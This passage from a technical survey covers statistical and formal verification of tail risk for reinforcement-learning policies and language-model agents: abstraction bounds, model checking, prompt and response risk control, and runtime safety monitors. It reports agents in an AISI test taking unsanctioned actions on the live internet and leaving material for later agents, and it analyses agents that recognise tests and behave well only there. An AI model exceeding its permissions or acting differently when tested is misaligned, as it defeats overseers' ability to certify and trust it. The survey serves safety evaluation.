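The evaluation also covered a neural policy for Light-Dark, trained with BetaZero. The simplified model was about five times faster than the original and again separated this policy from the dangerous sequence. It is therefore useful for quickly discarding bad plans, but the narrow brackets are estimates, not guarantees.

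### Bounds that hold in every state

An abstraction can include everything that any concrete state in a group might do, instead of measuring an average error. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this for neural policies in environments with continuous states. Each abstract state is a box, for example all positions between 2.0 and 2.1 metres combined with all speeds between 0.5 and 0.6 metres per second. Interval arithmetic computes a new box that contains every possible successor, and the process repeats from there until it reaches a failure or a fixed number of steps k. The highest failure probability in the abstract model is then an upper limit on the real probability of failure within k steps from any concrete state in the initial boxes.

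This bound has no ε and no division by α, because no concrete run can do worse than the abstract model allows. If the boxes also record the return so far, the threshold formula gives a lower bound on the CVaR, as it does for an interval MDP learned from data. Merely bounding the transition error in every state would cover rarely visited states, but the guarantee would be weaker because the errors would still add up over the run and the CVaR bound would still contain 1/α.

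The resulting bounds are pessimistic. For the robot on icy streets, an abstraction without weather would have to allow any failure probability between 0 and 0.2 for each delivery. The worst case is ice every day, which gives a CVaR of 5.2 at α = 0.05. The true value is 8, so 5.2 is a valid lower limit, unlike the 8.9 from the averaged model, but a test based on it would reject many acceptable robots. Splitting the abstract states by weather would remove the problem. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random, using more precise shapes than boxes and a better method for splitting them.

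Both methods need a description of the environment. The 2020 method assumes deterministic dynamics apart from action failures with known probabilities. Delgrange and colleagues' method needs only samples, but its guarantee is statistical and concerns averages.

### Building only the states that a policy reaches

Abstraction may be unnecessary if the environment's probabilities are known and its states are discrete. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects neural policies to Storm, a widely used model checker. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds the possible next states to the model. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain that contains only the states this policy can reach. The size of the network does not matter, because the tool uses only its outputs.

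Counting only the states a fixed policy can reach can shrink the problem enormously. Suppose there are four actions with two possible outcomes each, and different histories never lead to the same state. After ten steps the full MDP has about a billion possible states, but a policy that never randomises can be in only 1,024 of them. After 30 steps, however, that policy can be in about a billion states. Whether a policy can be checked therefore depends mainly on how much randomness the environment contains and how often different histories lead to the same state, so even an environment with a trillion states may be easy to check if little in it is random.

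For policies that randomise, earlier versions of this approach followed only the most probable action in each state. If a robot takes the fast route with probability 0.28, this would mean checking one that always takes the safe route, which has a CVaR of 9 instead of 8.5. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds the chain from the policy's actual action probabilities. In its experiments, these chains were smaller than the full MDPs, and checking the full MDPs ran out of memory sooner. Checking the full MDP also gives only bounds over all possible policies. But if a policy gives every action some probability, its chain contains every state that the full MDP can reach.

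Recent applications include *COOL-MC* (2026), on maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026). The sepsis model is small enough to check without this technique, so it doesn't test whether the technique scales, but it does show that a model checker can compute detailed properties of a trained policy, such as the probability that the policy reaches a particular kind of state.

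Once the chain is complete, the exact methods for checking a policy in a small known model apply to the learned agent, provided that the policy is frozen, the transition probabilities are correct and the chain fits in memory. If the network stores information from earlier observations, the state must include that information. For the total reward, the state may also have to include the return so far.

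If the chain is slightly too large to explore fully, the tool can explore the most probable branches first and assign the worst possible return to the rest, which gives a valid lower bound on the CVaR. If the transition probabilities come from data, confidence intervals can replace them, and the proof becomes a PAC guarantee. The examiner then needs samples only for the actions that the policy takes in the states it reaches.

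## Can such specifications constrain language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and then reads the result. Its state includes all the text it has read and written so far, so two runs almost never reach the same state, and the transition probabilities for the internet are unknown. Building the chain of reachable states is therefore infeasible for most of these agents. An examiner can still test whole runs, but must first supply a way to score each run, a distribution of tasks and a fixed system.

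For a language-model agent, a score for each run takes the place of the return. A percentile specification needs only a score that puts runs on the correct side of a threshold. CVaR and variance average the scores, so the differences between scores must also be meaningful. Many developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that such rewards capture only the order of the answers. The CVaR of such a reward therefore has no clear interpretation.

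The tail also depends on how the examiner draws the tasks. Running each of 100 tasks 40 times gives 4,000 runs but only 100 independent draws of a task. If the agent always fails on 1 per cent of tasks, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample includes none of them, and repeating the sampled tasks will not reveal the failures. Finally, the distribution F can change if any part of the system changes, including the model's weights, instructions, tools, memory and temperature, which sets how random its output is.

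### Choosing a prompt under a tail limit

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the quantiles of a system's losses using the ordered losses on held-out data. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses these bounds to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives with every query. Here a higher loss is worse, so the tail contains the highest losses.

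1. Write a set of candidate prompts.
2. Draw queries from the expected use, generate a response to each query under every prompt, and score the responses.
3. For each prompt, compute a confidence band around the distribution of scores, and from it an upper limit on the VaR or CVaR.
4. Discard every prompt whose limit is above the permitted value.
5. Choose the most helpful of the remaining prompts.

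If the examiner divides δ among the prompts, the limits hold for all of them at once, so the last step can reuse the same data.

Zollo and colleagues compared 20 prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 queries. They required, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 92.5 per cent of responses have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, which is a percentile specification with α = 0.075. The most helpful prompt broke this limit on separate test data. In the response at the 92.5 per cent quantile of toxicity, the model suggested a bomb to a user who had asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. The prompt chosen to satisfy the limit met it, and with that prompt the model refused to answer the same question.

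The guarantee still allows 7.5 per cent of responses to be arbitrarily toxic. With δ divided among 20 prompts, an exact binomial test on 3,500 queries passes a prompt with up to roughly 220 toxic responses at α = 0.075. Even a prompt with no toxic responses could not pass at a level below about 0.0017, so bounding rarer failures would require more queries or extrapolation. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the original quantile bounds often overestimate the risk, which leads developers to reject acceptable prompts.

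### Filtering responses to limit CVaR

Chen and colleagues filter the responses and leave the prompt unchanged. An automatic grader scores each response, but the CVaR limit applies to the scores people would give. For each query in the calibration data, they generate several responses and obtain both scores for each. For each possible cut-off on the grader's score, they record the worst (highest) human score among the responses below it, or 0 if there are none. Raising the cut-off admits more responses, so it never lowers this worst score or its CVaR. They then choose the highest cut-off for which a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the CVaR stays within the limit, both there and at every lower cut-off.

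This works even with a poor grader. If the grader often gives toxic responses low scores, the procedure chooses a stricter cut-off, and the model has to generate more responses before one passes.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 queries, with 40 responses to each from the language model LLaMA 2 7B. They used 60 per cent of the queries to choose the cut-off and the rest to check it. At tail levels of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the measured CVaR stayed within the permitted values, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on the toxicity scale. However, the "human" scores came from the toxicity classifier Detoxify, not from people, and the grader was a deliberately biased version of the same classifier.

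Chen and colleagues promise a finite-sample guarantee in their introduction, but the theorem for their main method holds only as the number of queries approaches infinity, because it uses a normal approximation. With 6,000 queries and α = 0.1, the tail contains 600 queries and the approximation is plausible. At α = 0.001 it would contain six, and if none were toxic, the estimated error would be close to zero. Textbook intervals have the same flaw, which is why an agent can be certified with them after ten clean runs. Chen and colleagues also test the DKW bound, which is valid for any sample size. At α = 0.1 it assigns the worst possible score to 17.5 per cent of the tail, so if that score is 1, the bound cannot be used to certify any limit below 0.175.

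The guarantee may also fail if the deployed model makes more attempts to answer than were made in calibration. During calibration, a query scores 0, meaning harmless, if none of its responses passes the cut-off, because the model then declines to answer. Chen and colleagues suggest saving computation in deployment by generating responses until one passes. If each response to a provocative query passes with probability 0.01, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of 40 calibration responses passes and the query scores 0. A deployed model that keeps trying will eventually answer, possibly with a toxic response that the grader missed. To keep the guarantee, the deployed model must also decline after the same number of attempts.

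### Fine-tuning against the tail

Choosing a prompt or a cut-off leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer can also fine-tune the weights with the policy gradient for CVaR to improve the worst outcomes.

But which runs fall in the worst fraction α depends on the tasks as well as the model. Suppose 5 per cent of queries are so provocative that every response to them scores worse than any response to an ordinary query. At α = 0.05, the gradient then comes only from the provocative queries, and the model could become less helpful on ordinary ones without affecting the objective. The developer therefore needs a separate term for helpfulness. A flawed grader is also more dangerous in training than in a filter, because training reinforces any toxic responses that the grader misses.

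*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trains a model with an objective that accounts for a later calibration step, which enforces a limit that can be on CVaR. In the paper's experiments, this performed significantly better than calibrating a model after ordinary training. The guarantee requires losses that change in only one direction as the control setting changes, and data whose order carries no information. The paper describes language-model alignment as a promising application, so its results do not show how well the method works for agents.

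### Monitors that learn a small Markov model

A test before deployment gives one probability for the whole run, while a monitor can estimate the remaining risk during the run. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), does this with a small Markov chain. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no features that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Three features give at most eight abstract states.

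The monitor's designer records runs of the agent, translates them into abstract states and counts the transitions between states to estimate a Markov chain. The designer also adds one imaginary observation of each transition that an expert considers possible, so that none of these transitions has zero probability in the chain. While the agent runs, a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current abstract state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

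Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor prevented most unsafe behaviour, but at least 87 per cent of its runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warning the agent kept it far more useful.

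If the chain were exact, a monitor that stops the agent would limit the probability of a violation to 1 − θ. A run either stops immediately or starts in a state where the risk is at most 1 − θ, and stopping later can only prevent violations. This argument does not cover warnings, because the chain describes an agent that received none. At θ = 0.9 the limit would be 10 per cent, but the agent with warnings violated the safety rules in 14 per cent of runs.

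In driving simulations with Apollo, which does not use a language model, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3 and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but caused false alarms in every safe scenario.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also prove a PAC guarantee for the learned chain. It requires between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks, with an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. They used 30 runs per task, and state that their experiments test whether the monitor is useful but do not certify it. A weaker guarantee, for a single safety property, requires at least 185 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the same number is enough to estimate one failure probability directly from whole runs, without a chain. An error of 0.1 is also twice the probability of the entire tail at α = 0.05.

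More runs would not remove errors in the abstraction. Suppose that when the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on, it returns in time in 95 per cent of cases, but in the other 5 per cent it has forgotten about the stove and will not return. The features are the same in both situations, so the chain correctly gives an average probability of 0.95 for staying safe. With θ = 0.9 the monitor never intervenes, even when a violation is certain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover an inadequate abstraction. The guarantee therefore describes the real agent only if the abstract state contains everything from the agent's history that affects the risk.

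*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that keeps updating an MDP as the agent works. Developers define the states by hand, such as "collecting information" and "trying to fix the bug" for an agent that repairs software. The monitor estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies and passes the MDP to the model checker Storm. The paper presents a proof of concept, without an error bound or measurements of how well the monitor's predictions match the agent's behaviour. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes constructing the abstract states from recorded runs.

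To predict whether the agent will succeed, *AgentGuard* also uses the highest success probability any policy could achieve. Suppose one tool fixes a bug with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, and the agent chooses the better tool in a quarter of cases. The highest achievable probability is 0.9, but the agent succeeds with probability 0.375. To predict the agent's success, the model checker must also account for how often the agent chooses each tool.

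### Ten incidents in 122 runs

Test results for language-model agents show how much the sampling assumptions matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The table gives 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of such a run, calculated from the published counts.

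| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 10.0–36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 0.1–14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 4.0–14.6% |

The last row describes a hypothetical system that picks among the seven models in the same proportions as this test. More runs of Mythos 5 would probably have raised the pooled rate, even with no change to any model. If all models had the same rate and all runs were independent, the chance of at least nine of the ten incidents occurring in Mythos 5 runs would be about 1 in 3,000.

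Pooling also changes whether the results refute a specification. Suppose an agent must avoid unsanctioned action with probability at least 0.95. The pooled interval contains 5 per cent, so it neither establishes nor refutes the specification. The interval for Mythos 5 lies entirely above 5 per cent, so it refutes the specification under the conditions of the test. The five other models had no incidents in 44 runs between them, but certifying even one model at this level requires 59 runs without an incident.

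All four intervals assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent. AISI found that one agent left instructions, accounts and other material on the internet, which later agents discovered and used. The ten incidents therefore contain less information than ten independent ones. In an extreme case, the 122 runs might behave like about twelve groups in which either every run fails or none does. The ten incidents would then count as one failed group out of twelve, with an interval from 0.2 to 38 per cent.

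AISI also ended the evaluation because it found an incident. A Clopper-Pearson interval assumes a number of runs fixed in advance, which is another reason not to take the interval's stated confidence literally. The counts are also not enough to compute a CVaR, which requires a severity score for every run.

### When deployment differs from the test

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and some task descriptions contained errors. AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Even if the interval is narrow, the rate under test conditions is weak evidence of how often an agent with different tasks or permissions would behave this way.

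If the tasks change, the stated confidence applies only to the old ones. If the examiner knows that no task becomes more than ten times as likely, they can multiply the upper limit on the failure probability by ten, so 299 clean runs would show a limit of 10 per cent instead of 1. Without such a factor, the test gives no limit for the new tasks. For example, an attacker who can choose the task may repeat the one request in a million that makes the agent fail.

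Zollo and colleagues demonstrate a correction for a known change in the queries. They had 40,000 scored responses to ordinary queries and 38,961 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. A classifier estimated how much more common each type of query was in the second set, and the method used those estimates to resample the scored data. The uncorrected limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, which failed because the measured value was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The corrected limit of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the measured value.

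This experiment concerned the median, which is much easier to bound than a tail. If some queries are 20 times as common in deployment, resampling keeps only about a twentieth of the scored data. The correction also assumes that the same query has the same score distribution in both settings, and that the unscored queries represent the deployment. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) develops a method for data that change over time or that an adversary chooses. The method adjusts its control as losses arrive, so it can react to a new danger only after that danger has caused losses.

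An update to the agent creates a new policy with its own return distribution, so the old certificate no longer applies. Zollo and colleagues warn that a provider may change the model behind its interface without the user's knowledge. An agent that stores notes between tasks can change even without an update. To certify a failure rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs 299 runs without a failure for a single version, but 692 per version if they release 52 versions a year and want that confidence to cover all the certificates at once.

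When agents influence each other during a test, the interval is too narrow, as in AISI's evaluation. Influence during deployment can make the total harm worse than separate tests suggest. If 100 agents each fail independently with probability 0.01, the chance that ten or more fail together is less than one in ten million. If they all copy the same mistake, that chance is 1 per cent. Separate tests would not reveal the difference, so the examiner has to test the whole group and count each group run as one sample.

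A similar problem arises inside one agent when several safeguards can fail together. Two detectors for private data that each miss 1 per cent of cases would both miss one case in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but may both miss as many as one in 100 if they are not. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation, whatever the correlation between failures. The bound still depends on having correct failure probabilities for the individual components.

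An agent that recognises tests undermines the certificate even if the tasks and the software stay the same. Suppose it fails in 5 per cent of deployed runs, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.5 per cent, and it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 clean runs and being certified as failing at most 1 per cent of the time. If it behaved the same way in tests as in deployment, this chance would be about one in five million. More test runs would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 per cent rate. To correct the certified limit, the examiner would have to divide it by the share of tests that the agent does not recognise, which is generally unknown.

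The error can also go in the other direction, because an agent that thinks its surroundings are fictional may take actions it would avoid in reality. AISI has not determined to what extent its agents believed the scenario was fictional, so the ten incidents could overstate or understate how often such incidents would occur outside a test.
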